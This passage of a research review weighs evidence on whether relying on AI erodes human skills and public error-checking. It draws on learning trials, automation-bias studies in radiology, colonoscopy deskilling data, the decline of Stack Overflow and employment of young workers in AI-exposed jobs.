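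The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. This is the trial's most important result for verification, but also one of its less secure ones, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison in advance. They also gave the quiz straight after the task, so we don't know how much of the gap would have remained a month later.

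An older classroom trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In revision sessions covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum, students practised with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam without any help. Some also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window while they practised. Their practice marks were 48% higher than those of students without AI, but their exam marks were 17% lower. Others had a tutor version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of answers. Their practice marks were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam marks were about the same.

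GPT-4 answered only about half of the problems correctly, as the education news site The Hechinger Report noted, and its method was wrong 42% of the time, so some students may have done badly because they learned wrong methods. The tutor version included input from teachers, so it may have been more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results that wrong answers from the AI can't explain. The researchers ran three online trials with 1,222 people in total. In the two on fractions, they gave GPT-5 the correct solution to each problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" got it at once. After 11 or 12 problems, they removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems. The third trial used reading-comprehension questions. Participants could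 skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. To remove people who could not do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because the AI could solve the problems for people who couldn't. The AI group therefore kept its weakest members, while the other group lost them. In the repeat, Liu and colleagues decided whom to drop using a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap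 in skipping was no longer statistically significant. It seems fairly well established that people do worse on these tasks after losing the AI, but less certain that they give up more easily.

Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions, but those with AI had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to make an effort once it was taken away. Either problem would make a checker miss errors. Reluctance could wear off by the next day, though, while the lost practice would still need to be made up. Because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, their results don't separate the two.

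Another weakness of online trials is that people told to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI did so, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to make sure participants followed the rule. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help. If some of their group without AI used a chatbot on the last three problems, it raised that group's scores, and the real effect is smaller than the table suggests.

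In a few trials, researchers waited longer before testing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews two with opposite results. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. Fan also cites a review that found only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet minimum standards, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

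### The dispute over brain measurements

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment in this area and one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to no tools or the reverse. Those who gave up ChatGPT did not fully recover, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of accumulating "cognitive debt".

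Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also object that the analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, with no clear account of how it corrected for them. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about 50 false positives. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how hard participants' brains were working. Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions, such as one passage reporting that in the fourth session people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, and another reporting the reverse.

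People have less to do when a chatbot writes their essay, so we would expect less brain activity during the task, and this doesn't show that they have lost anything. Only the fourth session could show a lasting loss, but it had just 18 participants, reused essay questions they had already seen, and had no comparison group that kept the same tool. The results on quoting don't fit the idea of debt very well either, since people who used a search engine quoted as accurately as people who used nothing.

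### What separates harmful from harmless use

In *Is AI making us stupid?* (July 2026), the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues argue, much as Meng does, that how much a person's skill suffers depends on how much mental work they hand over. A student with a mathematics problem can have the AI submit the answer, read through its solution, ask for an explanation, or ask only how to begin. Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory. Training hardly improves these, so disuse may not harm them much, although years of schooling do seem to change them a little. On this view, people lose the skills they hand over but can still relearn them.

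Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings give some idea of what this looks like in practice. They sorted the engineers who had the chatbot by how they used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
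| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 engineers in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The engineers in the third row, who wrote code and asked the chatbot what was wrong with it, were the slowest and learned the least. When an AI critic also fixes the errors, it takes over the part of the work that teaches people to find them.

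These groups are very small, and the engineers chose how to use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues' second trial shows how misleading comparisons between self-selected groups can be. Participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. The group that never had AI solved 77%. Ignoring the AI doesn't teach fractions, so the 89% probably reflects the kind of person who ignores it, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. Some of the answer-seekers' low score must also reflect the kind of people they were. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is safer, and it shows that access to AI lowered scores by 6 points, or by about 7 if the whole loss fell on the 88% who used it.

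*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) partly addresses this flaw. Participants solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help at a price the researchers set at random. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzles correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. That comparison still has the flaw, because participants chose whether to ask. The random price is more useful because it changes how much people rely on AI independently of their ability. Researchers could use it to measure how much people cut their own effort as help gets cheaper, which is close to the effort elasticity on which the knowledge-collapse model depends.

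Fan points out that researchers can assign people a tool but not a way of thinking. Someone can click through a series of hints without reflecting on any of them, and someone else can study a complete answer line by line. All these trials make it plausible that cooperation matters more than passive access, but no trial that Fan reviews randomised cooperation.

### Tutors built to protect learning

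Schools and developers can at least choose the tool, and trials of some tools have had better results. An early one, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), tested 274 people on mathematics problems. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help improved by about 2%. The study found no statistically significant difference between the gains from ChatGPT's hints and those from human tutors' hints.

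Having the AI judge a person's own attempt also seems to work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which an AI evaluated 968 people who practised responding with empathy. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Asking for more effort doesn't always help, though. In a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change. Many novices did not know what to do with the prompts.

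Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report less encouraging results from the largest school trial, a two-year study in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. It tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy that coached students without giving answers. Students who had the tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Almost everyone tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

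So a carefully designed AI tutor can be harmless partly because students ignore it. At home, a student who dislikes its hints can open a chatbot that gives the answer. The trial by Bastani and colleagues didn't measure how many students would do this, because it assigned each student one tool to use in class.

Other designs have students do more than chat. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three tools for learning to program: a plain chatbot, a chatbot that acted as a teacher, and a tool that combined guidance with a workbench where learners ran and repaired their own code. An automatic judge tested the programs. Of the programs that earned credit, 68% showed mastery of the method in the workbench group, compared with 45% in the plain chatbot group and 32% in the chatbot teacher group. A passing program was therefore poor evidence that its author understood it. The groups were probably small, since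 the shares of learners who mastered both problems (36.8%, 17.6% and 11.1%) match 7 of 19, 3 of 17 and 2 of 18.

The think tank AEI reports on a larger trial by Chung and colleagues, in which more than 700 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. For half of them, software also chose the next problem based on their performance, and these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others. The Hechinger Report adds that the students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and that beginners gained the most. Since every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether they learned more than they would have without AI.

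Most of these trials used older models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or between short and long courses. This gives some reason to think the older results still apply, but both models were chatbots that answered questions, whereas coding agents now carry out whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using agents, because composing a question made some engineers in their study think about the problem.

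### Catching errors while the AI is present

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they were told came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

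| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The figures compare images with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without AI, so some of the gap could come from the images with wrong suggestions being harder. The system was also wrong on 30% of images, which is unrealistic. Such frequent errors gave radiologists more reason to become suspicious than they would have in a clinic, where errors are rarer and probably easier to miss.

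A small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, this could be partly luck, but it agrees with the mammography result that experience protects people from bad advice.

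*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Apparently, knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, and physicians also need medical knowledge to recognize which answers to distrust. If that is right, the two kinds of experiment are connected. Novices who rely on AI learn less about finding errors, and people who know less are more likely to accept the next error. None of these trials followed the same people through both steps, so the connection is an inference.

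AI can also worsen performance outside medicine. In a 2023 trial, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 on tasks within its ability and on one chosen to be beyond it. Shen and Tamkin report that the consultants completed 12.2% more tasks on average with AI, but Fan notes that they performed worse on the task beyond its ability. The the trial is dated as a measure of what AI can do, because newer models can do many things that GPT-4 could not. But the consultants could not tell from a fluent answer which kind of task they had. Shen and Tamkin also count consulting among the fields where less skilled workers gain most from AI, which is the opposite of what Meng's "reversal of fortune" requires.

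People also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, while doctors who could consult it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who could not. More human checking would not have helped here, and would probably have done harm if it had led doctors to overrule the model more often.

AI can improve results even when the radiologists using it are prone to automation bias. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. The total harm from bad advice depends on how often the advice is bad, and in this trial the benefits were clearly larger.

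Experience adds less to average accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong. On Dratsch and colleagues' figures, if the AI is wrong on 30% of images, very experienced radiologists are right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%. If it is wrong on 2%, the figures are about 82% and 79%, assuming that people react to rare errors as they did to common ones. A hospital that pays for average accuracy therefore has much less reason to pay for experience when AI errors are rare, even though very experienced radiologists still correctly read more than twice as many of the images that the AI gets wrong. Paying for average accuracy is reasonable if each mistake does the same limited damage wherever it occurs, but less so if every hospital uses the same AI and they all miss the same cancers.

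### From individuals to a population

Nearly all of these experiments tested people one at a time, over periods from a few minutes to a few months. They can show that a person has lost or failed to gain some skill. They give much less evidence about whether anyone else is worse off, and the usual design would miss such a loss even if it were large. For example, if half the students in a class used AI and this led everyone to stop discussing their mistakes with each other, both halves would learn less, but the difference between their marks wouldn't show it. To detect the loss, researchers would have to compare whole classes or firms. Oreopoulos and Low assigned students in clusters, but they measured each student's mathematics, not whether students corrected one another.

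Testing people separately also hides whether they make the same mistakes. We can use the mammography figures to see how much this could matter. Suppose an AI is wrong on one image in ten, and radiologists who see the same suggestion otherwise err independently. The table shows how often all the radiologists reading an image get it wrong when they use the same AI, and when each uses a different AI with unrelated errors.

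| Readers per image | Inexperienced, same AI | Inexperienced, different AIs | Very experienced, same AI | Very experienced, different AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |

Each reader is exactly as accurate with a shared AI as with a separate one, so an experiment on individuals would find no difference. But ten inexperienced readers who share an AI all fail about 7,000 times as often as ten who use separate ones. Experience also makes a bigger difference in a group. A single very experienced reader is wrong about four-fifths as often as an inexperienced one, but ten very experienced readers who share an AI all fail only about a fiftieth as often as ten inexperienced readers who share one. How often all ten fail is what matters for a best-shot good, where one person who sees the error can correct it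 for everybody. These figures are only illustrative, because some images are hard for everyone and AI systems from different companies probably make some of the same mistakes. The true advantage of separate systems must therefore be much smaller than 7,000-fold.

Some evidence suggests that people who use AI become more alike. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which participants learned about a topic from either an AI or a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. The AI group's advice was shorter, less helpful and less distinctive, so the similarity outlasted the use of the AI, at least briefly. Denton and colleagues cite several other studies in which AI users converged on common ideas, but they treat the effect on shared knowledge as speculation. Similar advice also doesn't imply shared error, since the AI may be right.

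*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closer to studying joint checking. Radiologists read mammograms in pairs and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then, after a break of at least six weeks, with it. This design lets researchers compare how many cancers both readers miss with and without a shared AI. However, the readings with AI always came second, so researchers could mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the AI. Half of the mammograms also came from women with cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, and people look harder when they expect to find cancer in half of the images.

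None of the trials described here measured whether AI use makes people correct shared knowledge less often. Shen and Tamkin's engineers could fix errors in their own code, but they had no shared page to correct and no colleagues who would later run into the same error. An engineer would have received the same score whether they explained an error to everyone or only fixed it.

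## Field data on public knowledge, professional practice and the supply of successors

Stack Overflow is one of the best field records of people checking each other's work, because every question and answer on it is dated. Users posted about 60,000 questions and answers a week before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and about 40,000 a week six months later. The site had already been shrinking for years, so the drop alone doesn't show what effect ChatGPT had.

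Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were for university and research mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. Their model is

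$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t})=\alpha_p+\lambda_t+\beta\,T_{p,t}+\epsilon_{p,t}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the usual level of activity on site *p*, $\lambda_t$ is whatever raised or lowered activity on all the sites in week *t*, and *T* is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. That leaves $\beta$ to capture the change that only Stack Overflow went through. The estimate was −0.163, a fall of 15% on average over the six months. When they estimated each week separately, the fall reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too, which would make both figures too low.

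The 25% fall covers both questions and answers, although Kallel and El Louadi describe it as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so answers must have fallen by more. Experienced users in particular answered less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answers get less attention when fewer people visit. If so, the reputation Lundblad sought is now less valuable, which weakens one of the few private rewards for checking other people's code.

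The early losses extended beyond beginners and bad posts. Users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts wrote about 22% fewer than the comparison sites would predict, and those with more than 100 wrote about 15% fewer. First-time users wrote only 8% fewer, although Burtch and colleagues, using a different method, found a sharp fall among newcomers. The votes that posts received did not change.

Nobody can extend this comparison to the present. Good models have since become available in Russia and China and have become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites are no longer unaffected. What we have for later years is a simple count of new questions, which PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, took from Stack Overflow's public database:

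| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014. Questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three years. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against blaming AI for all of the later fall, because a moderation strike in 2023 and changes to the site's policy on AI-written content also affected the counts. Newcomers had long had other reasons to stay away. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. AI is probably the main cause of the collapse, but its exact share is unknown.

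### Easy questions left first, but hard ones left too

A forum that loses only its easy questions may not lose much. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics with many existing posts, which gave AI models the most to learn from. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy, accessible knowledge first, while more complex knowledge persists.

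But these are shares of a total that fell sharply. Applying the Python shares to the whole site gives a rough estimate of how the numbers changed. In 2022 users asked about 111,000 questions a month, of which about 17,000 (15%) were advanced. In December 2025 they asked 3,314, of which about 1,800 (54%) were advanced. By this estimate, advanced questions fell by nearly 90% and basic ones by more than 99%. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall decline, to 80% below the earlier trend. Even then, the number of advanced questions would be down by more than a quarter.

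The sorting is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Four people rated 324 questions by hand, and Han and colleagues used the 124 on which all four agreed as their standard for the model. The other 200 were presumably harder to classify. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code people post, suggests a much smaller change in the same direction. It rose only 4.9% above its earlier trend across 13 languages.

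Little is lost when someone asks a chatbot a question that was already answered in 2012. The archive still holds about 24 million questions that anyone can read, but it can't cover software that came out last year, and more of its advice will become outdated. Easy questions also gave less experienced programmers something they could answer. Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing this way into the field, particularly in the most popular languages.

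### Where the reasoning went

The fall in posts may mean that people are reasoning less, but Kallel and El Louadi caution that people may only have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Han and colleagues note that activity on Reddit, a site centred on social interaction, did not fall in the same way. People have therefore not simply given up on online communities.

*Coding Alone?* (2026) follows individual programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code. Their output is less closely linked than it used to be to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions. So they are still working, but less of their work involves talking to others in public. Their contacts with new people and other projects declined less sharply. The paper does not establish whether the same conversations now happen elsewhere.

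Relocation would harm shared knowledge more than unaided skill. Suppose a programmer who once would have posted a question now works through it just as carefully with a chatbot. That person can still find the next fault, so the population's skill hasn't changed. But nobody else can read the correction, as with the privately repaired byte-count code. A correction posted on a company wiki reaches only colleagues. If the AI company trains on the conversation, its next model may pass the correction to millions of people, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the company alone then controls the data. Lost skill would be worse than any of these, because nobody would make the correction at all.

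Wikipedia has held up far better than Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that its human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because automated crawlers more than made up for the loss. Han and colleagues, citing research that includes *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), report that growth in views and edits has stagnated, especially on subjects that AI already covers well. Wikipedia may have lost less because people can write or correct an article without waiting for someone to ask a question. Any reader can also correct an article, so even a modest loss of readers could matter. Views, edits and posts measure verification capacity only indirectly, and how long errors stay on a page would be a better measure.

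AI also creates work for the people who still check information. Stack Overflow effectively banned posts written by ChatGPT within a week of its release, leaving volunteers to enforce the ban, and the 2023 moderation strike was over the site's policy on AI-generated content. The figures on this burden come from offices. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (a different paper from Kallel and El Louadi's, with the same main title), cites a survey in which 40% of full-time employees had received seriously flawed AI-generated work in the past month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance. In a firm of 1,000 people, that is close to 800 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs, even if nobody received more than one. In another survey Lovett cites, 60% of employees trusted AI output enough not to check it routinely. Employers pay staff for the time they spend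 on repairs, but volunteer moderators are unpaid and can leave.

### Doctors working without the AI

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test of skill, because hospitals record what doctors find. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. When the rate is higher, fewer patients later develop bowel cancer.

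*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations, so the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

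Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called these the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in colonoscopy. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Allan Tucker, also through Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the endoscopy department had undergone major changes in the middle of the study. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it also compared autumn with winter during a pandemic, and the patients may have differed.

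Another result complicates the deskilling explanation. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). That was higher than the 22.4% they managed without it, but lower than the 28.4% they had managed without AI a few months earlier. They may have lost so much skill within three months that the AI could not make up for it, but it seems at least as plausible that something else, such as healthier patients or busier doctors, lowered detection both with and without AI.

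A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
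| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was gone. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they had many months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

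The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues (one of whom, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies) suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive without forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. But an average over the whole last phase would also hide a dip in the first few weeks, when a hospital whose AI had just failed would be most at risk. Detection rates for each week after removal would show how fast doctors recover, and in Lambiotte's model that speed determines whether people return to unaided work.

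A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found that detection without AI held steady over three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, which seems fair. A randomised trial in which doctors alternate between periods with and without AI would help settle the question.

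### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Even doctors who keep their skills eventually retire, and Lovett examines how professions replace such people. Firms used to train juniors only as a by-product of needing them for routine work, a system Lovett calls "accidental alignment". Once AI does that work, a firm can save a junior's salary and later hire an expert whom another firm trained. Lovett estimates that if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the resulting shortage of experienced workers would not appear until sometime between about 2030 and 2045.

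Lovett describes a profession's expertise both as a public good and as a commons, like a pasture that too many herders use. The first description fits the presence of skilled people but not their working hours, since an hour spent on one client is unavailable to others. The pasture comparison is slightly off, because hiring an auditor doesn't use one up. The damage comes from not training new auditors to replace those who leave.

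Lovett expects juniors who work with AI to learn only part of verification. They would learn to notice when a report contradicts itself or makes no sense, but not when a well-written risk assessment rests on a wrong assumption about the market, because that takes knowledge of the market. Lovett goes too far in treating a gap between assisted performance and unaided skill as something that appears wherever researchers test for it, since the Norwegian trial found no loss of unaided skill. Lovett is more careful about whole professions, describing the depletion of expertise as a prediction and "not an observed outcome".

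The main evidence that firms are cutting junior posts comes from US payroll records. Lovett reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8%. In less exposed occupations, employment grew at similar rates at all ages. PPC Land's account of the paper omits the word "relative", although a relative decline can differ from the actual one. For example, if employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, a relative decline of 16% would mean an actual fall of about 12%.

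Interest rates are an obvious rival explanation, because they rose steeply in the United States in 2022 and 2023, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but this doesn't cover a firm that responds to higher rates by cancelling its graduate intake in software but not in sales. The period also starts a month before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain the earliest part of any fall. However, the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of assisting a person. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern unless those occupations were also the ones that had overhired. AI therefore seems likely to be part of the explanation, but we can't determine from the payroll data how large a part.

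Other data are mixed or weak:

- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. That doesn't rule out a fall in hiring, since a person who never got a job has no earnings to lose.
- Han and colleagues found that the salary premium for knowing a particular programming language fell more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. If each language were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would turn up about 17% of the time.
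- PPC Land reports that entry-level posts had fallen to 1% of vacancies in Australian advertising, but gives no earlier share to compare with.

Lovett interprets the missing jobs as lost training posts. Payroll records can't show this, because they don't record what a job teaches, and a graduate who is not hired at 23 may be hired at 27. Researchers could check by following the same graduates over time. Even those records would miss the second problem Lovett describes, in which firms keep hiring juniors but let AI do the thinking that used to train them.

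Lovett expects the damage to be worst in professions where AI can do the tasks that train novices and where work splits easily into separate pieces. It should be milder where regulators require supervised practice, where mistakes are immediately visible and dangerous, or where a professional association can enforce training standards. On this account, software, financial analysis and legal research are more at risk than medicine and engineering. Interest rates would not obviously produce the same ranking, so comparing professions over the next few years should help distinguish between the two explanations.

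### How to tell lost skill from private reasoning

Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring effort elasticity by comparing firms that adopt AI assistants at different times. The same comparison would also help to distinguish reasoning that has been lost from reasoning that now happens out of sight. Suppose engineers at firms A and B each write ten public answers or pages of documentation a month. Firm A introduces an assistant in January and its engineers drop to six each, while engineers at firm B, which has no assistant yet, stay at ten. The estimated effect is a loss of four per engineer per month.

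The calculation gets harder when firm B introduces the assistant in July. Suppose its engineers also drop from ten to six, while firm A's, still adjusting, drop from six to four. If firm A serves as the comparison, the effect on firm B looks like a loss of two, although the real loss is four. Common statistical methods make this comparison automatically, so Kallel and El Louadi recommend newer ones that avoid it.

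Kallel and El Louadi also want researchers to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop. They argue that collapse depends mainly on people giving up whole kinds of public work, which an average would not show. If ten engineers wrote 100 pages between them and now write 60, the average is the same whether each cut back to six pages or four stopped and the other six carried on as before.

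None of this shows what the engineers do in private. To find out, Kallel and El Louadi suggest agreements with companies to study internal channels, or tracking several public sites at once to see whether contributions lost on one turn up on another. The second method can't detect a move into private chats. It would also help to give the engineers at both firms a short test without AI before and after each introduction. If public contributions fall but scores on finding errors don't, the reasoning has probably moved out of public view. If both fall, the engineers have lost at least some of the skill.

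Even a well-run study would measure how public contributions respond to the adoption of AI, rather than measuring the model's elasticity directly. That response depends on both how much effort people make and how much of it they share. An engineer who works as hard as ever but stops writing documentation would look the same as one who has stopped thinking. Kallel and El Louadi tentatively suggest using differences in licensing rules, which might change how much professionals share for reasons unrelated to AI.

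It would be strong evidence against the collapse mechanism if public contributions held steady in fields that use AI heavily, after accounting for contributions that had moved elsewhere, or if people spent the time AI saves them on harder problems and published the results. The GitHub evidence shows little sign of the second so far, since programmers' output and their public participation have diverged, but it covers only one profession.

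## What people, employers and professions pay to keep skill

Engineers who stop practising their work without AI may have decided that the skill is no longer worth the effort. If they are right and nobody else is worse off, there is no problem to fix. But their choice can be bad for society if other people also benefit from the skill, if the engineers misjudge their own loss, or if competitors overtake anyone who slows down to practise.

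Suppose an hour of unaided practice costs an accountant 40 in lost output:

| Why the accountant skips the hour | Real value to the accountant | Value the accountant expects | Value to other people | Bonus lost to a faster colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fall on others | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Misjudgement | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition | 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

In every row the hour is worth 50 in total, more than it costs. The bonus is not a loss to society, because the colleague gets it. Accurate information would correct the misjudgement but would not change the accountant's decision in the other two rows. A rule that made everyone practise would remove the penalty for slowing down. Only the first row involves the public good of having skilled checkers, which would justify a subsidy even if everyone were well informed and nobody were competing.

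### Fear of losing skill has no price attached

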